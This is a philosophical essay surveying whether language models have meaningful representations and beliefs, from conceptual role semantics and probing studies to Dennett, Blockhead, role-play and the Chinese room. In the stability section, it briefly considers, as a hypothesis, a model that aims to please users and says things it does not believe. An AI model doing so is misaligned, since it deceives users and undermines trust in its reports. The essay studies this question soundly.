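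In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply conceptual role semantics to language models. They argue that reference matters less to meaning than people assume. The phrase "aphid-sized accordion" is meaningful although there are no such accordions. "Postage stamp" does refer to things, but people could accept stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. These all share a role. You pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. A model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "pay", "letter" and "deliver" has therefore learned an important part of what "stamp" means.

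Piantadosi and Hill think models can learn such roles from text because human thinking produced the text. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them, and a model might similarly recover some of the relations among people's concepts from what people write. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we cannot tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or training objective, and must examine how its internal states relate to one another. A historical theory would instead have us look mainly at how the model was trained.

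### Three objections to conceptual roles

If every inference contributes to a concept's meaning, people who disagree about anything may not share any concepts. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, they would mean different things by "tiger", and then by every word they connect with tigers. Philosophers call this problem *holism*, and it would be extreme for a language model, because each step of training changes many connections at once. A defender of this view could count only the inferences that define a word, but then "cat" and "dog" may have the same meaning, since by definition both imply "animal" and not much else.

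Block would rather give up the idea that two meanings must be either the same or different, and say instead that meanings can be more or less similar. This seems a reasonable concession. Two people's concepts of a tiger are presumably similar enough for most purposes, and researchers who compare a model's concepts with people's already measure degrees of similarity.

A second problem is that a conceptual role doesn't seem to determine when a thought is true. Jerry Fodor mocked the idea that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" could be a procedure for finding a certain sentence in a New York library. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) explains Fodor's complaint that such a search leads only to more words, never to Napoleon. Block replies that the second factor connects the word to Napoleon. That answers Fodor, but it means that conceptual role semantics can't show by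 itself that a language model's states are about the world. The model would also need the second factor, and Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with Cojocariu about whether text can supply it.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, and say that the right relations among concepts let one determine what a concept refers to. Twin Earth suggests otherwise, at least for words like "water", because Oscar and his twin have the same internal relations among their concepts but refer to different liquids. Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed a related point against Block, asking what prevents a sentence from having the role of "Water is greenish" but being true only if three is a prime number. Block replies, correctly, that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces this question, but he doesn't answer it.

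The third objection starts from Block's own definition, which says that a conceptual role mediates between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs. Millière and Buckner point out that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. They also doubt whether correlations learned by predicting words count as inferences.

One could object that a text-only model takes in and produces only text. Block can't require actual contact with objects, since his roles extend only to the surface of the body and he allows that a disembodied brain could have thoughts. But part of the role of "red" in a sighted person is that certain signals from the eyes trigger it, and nothing in a text-only model corresponds to that. The model would therefore lack much of the role of "red" but almost none of the role of "prime number". The objection is also weaker against systems that process images or control robots.

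### Colours and compass directions

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that thought experiments can't settle whether models have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide, and that researchers should look for it in the models themselves. She had already worked on two experiments that did this. Colour was a good place to start because a model trained only on text receives no visual input.

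In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared three language models of the time with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances correspond to how different two colours look to people. They put colour words into simple sentences, such as statements that an object is red, and averaged the activations to get one vector for each word. For the 18 most common colour words, they tested whether colours that look alike have words with similar vectors.

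The researchers measured the match between each model and the colour space with a score that runs from −1 to 1. The best layers of two of the models, BERT and ELECTRA, scored 0.24 and 0.23. A score of 0.24 means that, ignoring ties, the more similar of two pairs of colours is the same in the model and the colour space about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant match remained.

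The correspondence was therefore real but modest. A much simpler method, which gives every word one fixed vector, also scored 0.23, and a count of which words appear within three places of each other scored 0.17. The language models did somewhat better than these methods on a second test, which fitted a mapping from the words' vectors to the colours. Still, much of the structure of colour seems to be present in ordinary word statistics, which makes the result harder to interpret.

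Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could use such structure. They gave GPT-3 and four smaller models grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with a direction such as "north" or "east" according to where the 1 was. They then tested the models on directions missing from the examples, such as "south" and "west". In the colour version, which used numerical colour codes, a model might be given 63 labelled colours, most of them close to red, and then have to name shades of blue.

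A model could have memorised colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole arrangement. If "north" is on the right in a rotated grid, "south" must be on the left. Someone who knows how the directions relate can work this out, but remembering the usual answers doesn't help. In a third condition, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations.

| GPT-3's accuracy on labels missing from the examples | Normal | Rotated | Random | Guessing among relevant words |
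|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Spatial words such as "left" and "up" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | below 1% |

GPT-3 was often wrong, but it did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the normal ones and much worse in the random ones. The smaller models did little or no better than guessing on directions. The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". Even so, the similar results for normal and rotated worlds are hard to explain unless GPT-3 used relations among the words.

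In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take the two studies as evidence that language models meet the structural condition for representation. The studies support a correspondence, but Abdou and colleagues did not test whether their models used it, and Patel and Pavlick inferred GPT-3's internal structure from its answers without examining its activations.

Later researchers found that the internal spaces of larger language models also more closely resemble those of computer-vision models. Others looked for maps of space and time, or for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT, and began changing activations to see the effects. Such interventions are needed to test whether a model meets the exploitation requirement.

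### Can a system that only handles text exploit the world's structure?

Williams asks what it would take for a text-only model to meet both of Shea's requirements. He thinks there is already some evidence for the first, sensitivity to internal relations. In a study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Pavlick, a model answering a question about Poland's capital added a vector to its activations, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. This suggests that the model uses a consistent relation between its vectors for countries and its vectors for capitals.

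The second requirement is harder to meet. The model's vectors may match real countries and capitals only because both match the way people write about them. If the model succeeds by tracking which words occur together, it exploits the correspondence with the words, and the correspondence with the world is a by-product. The colour results raise the same worry because simple word statistics did so well.

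The correspondence that explains the model's success depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most keep writing "Warsaw". A model that has not changed internally and still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

Much like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses training to decide between these descriptions, so he thinks fine-tuning can give a model the task of answering correctly. But he adds that even a model with only pretraining, whose task is just to predict text, might exploit the structure of the world to do so. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first find the right capital and then move away from it.

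He proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits a correspondence with the world. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital, so the pattern in the words differs from the facts. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the facts better, then to fit the word pattern better, and see which change improves the model's performance on its task more. If fitting the facts helps more, the model was exploiting a correspondence with the world.

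Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two models' activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct location. Pushing them away made the models clearly worse at saying which country a city is in, and pushing them closer helped a little. But the researchers didn't try the rival adjustment, which would push the activations towards the pattern in the words. Williams also objects that they scored the answers by whether they were true. Neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback, so he thinks they should have tested whether the answers became more or less probable as text.

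He concludes that handling only text does not rule out representing the world, but that nobody has yet shown that a text-only model represents the world by exploiting a structural correspondence. This seems to be the right reading of these experiments. The proposed test would be strong evidence about which structure a model relies on, although anyone who thinks human raters reward only agreement with their own beliefs will dispute what the model's task is.

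### What can inspection settle?

Structural theories allow researchers to answer more of the question by examining the system itself than historical theories do. If lightning made a copy of a trained network, researchers could measure the relations among its states and test their effects without knowing where it came from. They can do this more thoroughly in a language model than in a rat, because they can record every activation in the model, change any of them, and run the same input again.

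But the rotated worlds show a limit of this method. GPT-3 fitted its compass words to a grid with north on the right about as easily as to a normal one, because the relations among the four directions are the same either way. Those relations alone can't determine which direction "north" stands for. Adding more relations helps, since "north" is also connected with polar bears and Norway, and few other arrangements would fit all of these. But every relation could be the same on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is different.

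Inspecting a system's internal structure also can't determine what counts as success. Even if researchers traced every step by which a model arrives at "Warsaw", they would still need to know how people trained or use the model, and what had happened in Poland, to say whether the answer was a mistake.

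## Is it enough that a system behaves as if it had beliefs?

Historical and structural theories are attempts to explain what gives an internal state its content. But people attribute beliefs to one another without knowing anything about internal states. If a friend looks out of the window and picks up an umbrella, we conclude that she believes it is going to rain. Interpretationists and dispositionalists think this everyday practice shows what beliefs are. They hold that a system has beliefs if it behaves, or would behave, in the right ways.

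### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, as Frankish explains in *What are large language models doing?* (2024). From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume the system will do what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and expect it to act rationally. If a dehydrated animal can see a pool, we predict that it will go there, because it wants to drink and believes the pool contains water. If it also believes a predator is waiting there, we predict that it will stay away.

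Dennett held that a system really has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by treating it as having beliefs and desires. That includes chess computers. Someone playing against one has to consider whether it wants to capture a bishop, or thinks it should bring its queen out early. A programmer might not find any line of code that corresponds to the thought about the queen. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) makes the same point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People describe AlphaGo as wanting to win, and on Dennett's view it doesn't matter that nothing inside it is structured like a desire.

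Dennett thought that attributions of belief pick out *real patterns*, though his view can make beliefs sound like convenient fictions. In his sense, data contain a real pattern if they can be described more efficiently than by listing every detail. His example was the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. One five-square shape, the "glider", reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, so anyone who notices it can predict where it will be without calculating every square. Similarly, we can predict where someone will be at 8.15 far more efficiently from "she wants to catch the 8.15 train" than from a description of her muscles and nerves.

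Jerry Fodor thought that predictions based on beliefs and desires succeed because each belief is a distinct structure in the brain that helps to cause behaviour. On his view, such predictions could also succeed for a system that had neither beliefs nor desires.

### Beliefs as dispositions

Dispositionalists define beliefs and desires by what a system would do in various situations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a formula that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1984. In slightly simpler words:

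- A system desires that P if it tends to do whatever would make P true, supposing that its beliefs are correct.
- A system believes that P if it tends to do whatever would get it what it desires, supposing that P is true and its other beliefs are correct.

The friend with the umbrella wants to stay dry, and taking it would keep her dry if it rained. The formula defines belief and desire together, so we can't identify either from a single action. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may expect sunshine and want to stay dry, or expect rain and want to get wet. To tell which, we need to know what the person would do in other situations.

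In 2002 Eric Schwitzgebel proposed a version that also includes dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences. For example, someone who believes that the milk has gone off tends to pour it away, infer that they need more, and feel surprised if it tastes fresh. A system without consciousness cannot feel surprised, so it would be at best a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could find out that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. That seems right about beliefs but is less clear about desires, because some philosophers think that wanting something is being disposed to take pleasure in it.

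Neither interpretationism nor dispositionalism requires a belief to be a distinct internal state. The friend's belief about the rain might depend on one small group of neurons or on much of her brain, and she would have it either way. These views can still set other strict conditions on having beliefs. Davidson, also an interpretationist, denied that animals without language have them.

### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

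A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. By Stalnaker's formula, it seems to desire a certain temperature and to believe, when it turns the heating on, that the room is too cold.

Dennett accepted that a thermostat has beliefs, but only in a very thin sense. The same device could control the temperature of a fish tank, so we should not credit it with beliefs about rooms or boilers. In Frankish's paraphrase, it believes only that something is too something. Dennett thought it would become appropriate to attribute more specific beliefs to a device as it gained more ways of sensing and affecting its surroundings.

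Dennett also held that we should take the intentional stance only where it gives us predictions that we could not feasibly get from the other stances. This rule seems to exclude thermostats, because anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs. He was lenient about thermostats because he saw no non-arbitrary line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that it is merely convenient to treat that way. But there can be clear cases even where there is no sharp line, as a molehill is clearly not a mountain although no sharp line separates hills from mountains. An interpretationist can therefore say that a thermostat has no beliefs, or almost none, without giving up interpretationism.

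### Blockhead

Ned Block published a more serious objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a list, written by its programmers, of every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and sends the next line. The machine, which philosophers call *Blockhead*, could discuss any subject as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster because the programmers had done all the thinking.

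Suppose someone tells Blockhead that her train leaves at noon. It will advise her to pack by eleven and agree that she can't meet a friend for lunch. In a person, one belief about the train would help produce both replies, but Blockhead looks up each reply separately. If that means it has no belief about the train, then behaving as if it had beliefs is not enough, and how a system produces its behavior also matters.

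Interpretationists can answer that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose a person could type any of 1,000 sensible messages at each of 30 turns. The list would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So when a real system converses well on any subject, we can be sure that it is not consulting a complete list. This answer defends behaviour as evidence of belief, but not the claim that behaving in the right way is all there is to having beliefs, since that claim should also hold for imaginary machines.

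Another answer is to accept that a machine like Blockhead could have a mind. Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that any system with an input-output organisation comparable to a human brain's has a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever its internal structure. On this view, a look-up machine with the full range of human inputs and outputs would presumably have such a mind.

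A third answer is to add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them, and *supplemented* interpretationism, on which it must also meet further conditions. One such condition could be that the system does not work by look-up. This seems the best answer, because it makes the system's internal workings relevant without requiring a separate internal state for each belief.

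Language models meet this condition. The files that store them are far too small to hold replies to every possible conversation. Two experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein describe also show that such networks can learn general methods. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, because it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on new sums. It later lost the parts that stored the memorised answers.

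The other experiment used Othello-GPT. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and the researchers chose one of these and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network did just as well on those games as on the others. These results do not rule out that a language model sometimes recites memorised text, and it would take further tests of the model's activations to show that its general methods involve beliefs.

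### From answering questions to having a mind

In 2025 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, such as what the capital of France is, rather than from a theory of belief. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals.

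The argument's weak point is the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A pocket calculator also answers questions in a loose sense, but it does not follow that it knows anything. If "answering" is meant in a stricter sense that implies knowledge, a sceptic will deny that we can simply observe ChatGPT doing it. Blockhead would also seem to answer questions on every subject. Cappelen and Dever can rightly reply that we learn about other people's minds through conversation, without theories or brain scans, but we already have good reason to think that other people's replies come from minds like ours.

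Frankish reaches a more limited conclusion using Dennett's method. He asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a Balzac fan called Sally should go there if she wanted to see where he got married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these replies without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial it named Paris, but he still thinks the method justifies attributing millions of beliefs to it.

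A reader commenting on the blog post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends the design stance instead, treating training as the designer, much as evolution "designs" animals. But knowing that training shaped a model to hold good conversations does not let us predict which town it will name, so Frankish's argument still seems to hold.

He attributes only one basic desire to ChatGPT, which is to play the "chat game" by producing replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares it to a chess computer that wants only to play chess. ChatGPT has no needs and would gain nothing by informing or comforting anyone, so he sees no reason to think it wants to. People's words are also connected to the rest of their behaviour, which justifies attributing many more desires to them.

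That contrast is less clear for *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as code editors and web browsers. If a programming agent runs a test, finds an error, rewrites the code and runs the test again, we can predict its next step better by assuming that it wants the program to pass the test than by assuming that it wants to play the chat game. Frankish could still say that the agent has no needs, but his chess computer has none either.

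### Agents and the problem of stability

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a written backstory and a file of memories. A program recorded the agent's observations in the file and used a language model to pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions from them and plan the agent's day. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in its plans.

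It is hard to see what all these conversations had in common other than the goal of a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that interpretationism implies that such agents have beliefs and desires, as does any version of dispositionalism that does not require conscious experience. They suggest that an agent believes something when its memory file contains a sentence with that content. The sentence must also affect what the agent does, because storing a sentence, as an unread diary does, is not enough for belief.

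Goldstein and Levinstein are more doubtful. They accept that beliefs, desires and intentions seem to describe programming agents' behaviour naturally, but point out that users set the agents' goals and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Training, developers' instructions and users' requests also influence an agent's behaviour in conflicting ways. Goals set by others do not seem to rule out desires, because employees carry out other people's instructions and still want to finish the job. The conflicting influences are a bigger problem, since they may leave no coherent set of desires to attribute to the agent.

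Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs, because slight changes in a question can make a model behave very differently. If a model calls a plan safe when we ask whether it is safe, and dangerous when we ask whether it is dangerous, we can't predict its answers well by attributing either belief to it. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that a poetry session and a chess session involve different agents. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe.

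The second reply needs independent evidence, because otherwise any contradiction could count as a lie. If this reply is right, a model's answers should change when the user seems to want something different, but not when the wording changes in ways unrelated to what the user wants. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is, and regard it as an open question whether models have beliefs and desires.

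### Are chatbots only playing a role?

Instability is less surprising if a chatbot is playing a character. A language model learns from text written by people with conflicting opinions. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the model therefore starts with no fixed set of beliefs, but a prompt can narrow down the beliefs and desires of a hypothetical author. The same model continues a page of astronomy as an astronomer would and a page by someone who thinks the Earth is flat as that person would.

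Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we describe chatbots in terms of role play. We could then use words like "believes" to predict what a chatbot will do, as we do with a character in a novel, without supposing that it really believes anything. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) applies this to simple chatbots, but allows that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as developers enhance them. A longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between playing a role and really having desires.

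The role-play view explains some strange behaviour well. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes a version of the chatbot Claude that ran a vending-machine business and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude had no body, but a character in a story could easily make such a promise.

Shevlin has two objections to the stronger view that chatbots *only* play roles. The first is that users will find it hard to keep treating a chatbot as fiction when its makers have designed it to seem like a person. This is a good reason to worry about users, but it does not show that chatbots have beliefs. The second, more important objection is that we can predict a character in a play because the actor performing it has real beliefs and intentions. If nothing in a chatbot has beliefs, the stronger view needs another explanation for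 why our predictions succeed.

A defender could answer that the model stitches together patterns from human writing. Shevlin thinks this describes earlier models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than fine-tuned chatbots, which keep a steady character while they search the web, analyse pictures and take in new information. Their steadiness does not prove that they have beliefs, since a mechanism that tracks what a character would know could also explain the predictions. But a state that records a new fact, combines with other information and guides what the system does next plays much of a belief's role.

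He therefore suggests that language models may be *minimal cognitive agents*, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He treats belief as a matter of degree that depends on such things as how readily a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states, and how much emotion it involves. Human beliefs also vary in these ways. For example, people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but do not work out what this would imply about the rest of the world. A chess computer's "beliefs" are only about chess, whereas a language model's cover almost every subject. The model may, however, lose the beliefs it acquires in a conversation when the conversation ends.

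This approach is more informative than asking for a yes or no, because it gives researchers specific things to measure. But Shevlin deliberately sets aside the question of what gives states their content. Someone who accepts a historical theory could agree with all his comparisons and still deny that a model's belief-like states are about anything.

### Who or what would have the beliefs?

If a chatbot conversation reveals beliefs, it is not obvious what has them. The network is one candidate, but it can continue an astronomer's text and a flat-Earther's equally well, so no coherent set of beliefs predicts everything it produces. The hardware is another, but computers in different cities may handle successive messages in one conversation, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

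In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents even though many computers store and process it.

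Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because little more than a written transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that a language model also stores vectors from its processing of earlier tokens and uses them to process each new one. In the model Llama 3 70B, the 101st token draws on earlier tokens through 64,000 separate channels. These are real causal connections, but another computer with the same weights could recalculate the stored vectors from the transcript, so it is debatable how much they add to what Birch already acknowledged.

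The character a chatbot plays is another candidate for having beliefs. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) compare it to a queen that Roberta plays in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. We can predict the queen's behaviour from her desires, but Roberta's own beliefs and desires predict the same behaviour and also explain what happens when Roberta stops playing. So we don't need to attribute a second mind to the queen. Keeling and Street argue that no coherent mind like Roberta's is playing a chatbot's character, so an interpretationist should attribute the beliefs to the character itself.

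Keeling and Street contrast a chatbot's character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two castaways disagreed about what Wilson was thinking, nothing the ball did would prove either wrong. Two users who disagree about a chatbot's character can test their predictions by asking the chatbot questions. This is a good reason to distinguish the character from Wilson, but it supports attributing beliefs to it only if interpretationism is true, which Keeling and Street do not try to establish.

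For an agent with tools and a memory file, it may be most natural to attribute beliefs to the whole system. Suppose the file records that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and the agent's developers replace its language model overnight. If the agent still prepares for Thursday, its belief about the meeting seems to have survived the change. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account it has, because the file still exists and plays the same role in the agent's behaviour.

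The best bearer may therefore vary with the belief. A chatbot's belief about Balzac may show up in thousands of conversations, while its belief about a user's name may last for only one. The choice of bearer also affects how researchers should test for stability. If a chatbot tells one user that a bridge is safe and another that it is dangerous, this counts against attributing either belief to the network. But if each conversation has its own believer, the two believers may disagree, and researchers would have to look for instability within a single conversation.

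## Must the system be alive, conscious or made of the right material?

Blockhead seems to have no beliefs because it only looks up stored replies. John Searle argued that no program, however good, could give a machine beliefs. His main target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. One such story might say that a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he didn't, although the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood such stories.

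### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. They call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

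In slightly simpler words, his argument is:

1. Brain processes cause intentional states in people and animals.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentional states.
3. So the brain does not produce intentional states by running a program (from 1 and 2).
4. Anything that can produce intentional states must have causal powers equal to those of the brain (from 1).
5. So nobody can create intentional states just by writing a program. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers (from 2 and 4).

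The room supports step 2. Searle runs the whole program without understanding the stories, so running it is not enough for understanding them. A language model does arithmetic on lists of numbers, which a person could in principle do with pencil and paper, so the argument applies to language models too.

Step 2 is about all intentional states, whereas the room is about understanding a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any language. Searle later argued for step 2 more generally. According to SIUE's lecture notes *Searle*, his argument is that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone can't supply content because the same system of symbols can have infinitely many interpretations.

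Many of Searle's opponents could accept this. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, think that two models with identical weights can differ in whether their states represent anything, so they agree that a program is not enough. But they think a system also needs the right history, whereas Searle thinks it needs the brain's causal powers.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some people say that a subsystem of him would. Searle replies that his English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the supposed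 Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that we could also describe his stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

Searle's answer assumes that he would understand whatever a system inside him understood. In 1984 David Cole tested a similar assumption by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would know about releasing chemicals to their neighbours, but would wrongly doubt that together they produced someone who understood English. So whatever carries out a process need not share the understanding that the process produces, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the system he is running does not understand it.

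The thought experiment also leaves out how much work the man would have to do, and intuitions about a man with a rule book are a poor guide to a process that long. The language model Llama 3 70B performs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person doing one per second without sleeping would need more than 4,000 years to produce the first token of an answer.

Searle is right, though, that the systems reply gives no reason to think that the system understands. Defenders of the reply can point to the system's behaviour and program, but the two sides disagree about whether those are enough. A historical or structural theory of content could supply a reason, if the system met the theory's conditions. Neither kind of theory implies that the stomach understands anything, since it works on food and not on states that stand for food.

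The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle notes that anyone who gives this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, because it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this, and he neither sees what the camera records nor intends to walk. A causal theorist can reply that he doesn't need to know, see or intend any of this for the robot to have intentional states. No cell in a toad's brain knows that there is a beetle in front of the toad, but the toad may still represent one. Searle's answer to the robot reply therefore works only if his answer to the systems reply does.

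Others suggested a program that copies the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man running it by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they would reproduce the pattern of firing without the brain's power to produce intentional states.

### Which causal powers?

Searle allows that things other than brains could have this power. In his view, people are machines, so some machines can think, and an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could too. Martians might have intentional states even if their brains were made of different stuff. He calls this an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll can photosynthesize. He thinks intentional states depend on certain causal powers of the brain, which other materials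 might or might not share.

The Chinese room therefore shows at most that running a program isn't enough to give a computer intentional states. It leaves open whether a computer running a language model has them for some other reason, such as its chips sharing the relevant powers of the brain. Searle says that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, but he offers no test for the right kind.

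Searle also never says which of the brain's powers matter. A system presumably needs only those that produce intentional states, and not others, such as the power to displace liquid in a jar. Step 4 is then trivially true, as he intended, but it gives no guidance on what to look for in a toad or a computer.

More specific proposals appeal to material, life or consciousness. These are separate requirements, and a system can meet one without meeting the others.

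| System | Material like a brain's | Alive | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Brain tissue in a dish | Yes | Its cells are | Probably not |
| Oak tree | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Imaginary Martian with a silicon brain | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Language model on ordinary chips | No | No | Disputed |

Swampman, who has the right material but no history, would meet the first two requirements and probably the third.

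### Does the material matter?

*Multiple realisability* is the idea that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. If extraterrestrials with a completely different physiology kept away from fires and warned their children about them, it would be odd to insist that they couldn't believe fires are dangerous. This is a good reason to reject the view that only systems with neurons can have mental states, but Searle doesn't hold that view.

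Functionalism defines mental states by their causal roles, not by the material that fills those roles. Critics objected that even a crowd of people could then have a mental state. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Few readers will think that the stadium understood the sentence. An interpretationist can agree, because translating one sentence is very little behaviour from which to attribute beliefs.

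Another argument is based on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Suppose the patient, Maria, believes a bridge is unsafe. After each operation she still avoids the bridge, warns her friends about it and gives the same reasons. If beliefs require neurons, she must lose hers, suddenly or gradually, even though nothing she says or does changes. It seems more plausible that she keeps the belief.

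Philosophers usually make this argument about consciousness, and Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) collects several objections to it. Ned Block objects that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If the material matters, something does change during the operations, though the patient may not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that silicon parts could behave exactly like neurons. For example, the brain uses nitric oxide as a signal, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so the replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals. Seth concludes that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. He defends *biological naturalism*, which he defines as the view that only living things are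 conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

In another 2025 paper, Block distinguishes a causal role from its *realiser*, the physical mechanism that fills the role. A fragile glass breaks when hit, for example, and the realiser is whatever in its structure makes it break. Block objects that people who think the right computations are enough for consciousness have overlooked the possibility that the realiser matters too. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* credits him with looking for the biological mechanisms that matter, but says his attempt shows how hard they are to find.

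Seth and Block are writing about consciousness, and their arguments are much weaker when applied to content, unless content requires consciousness. If a cell in a toad's brain sometimes fired only to protect itself, neither Millikan nor Neander would have to count self-protection as part of what the cell's firing represents. Maria's silicon parts would need to preserve only whatever gives her belief its content. On a structural theory, that means the relations among her internal states that help her get around, not every effect of every molecule. Seth allows that computers can have some forms of intelligence without being conscious, because intelligence concerns what a system does.

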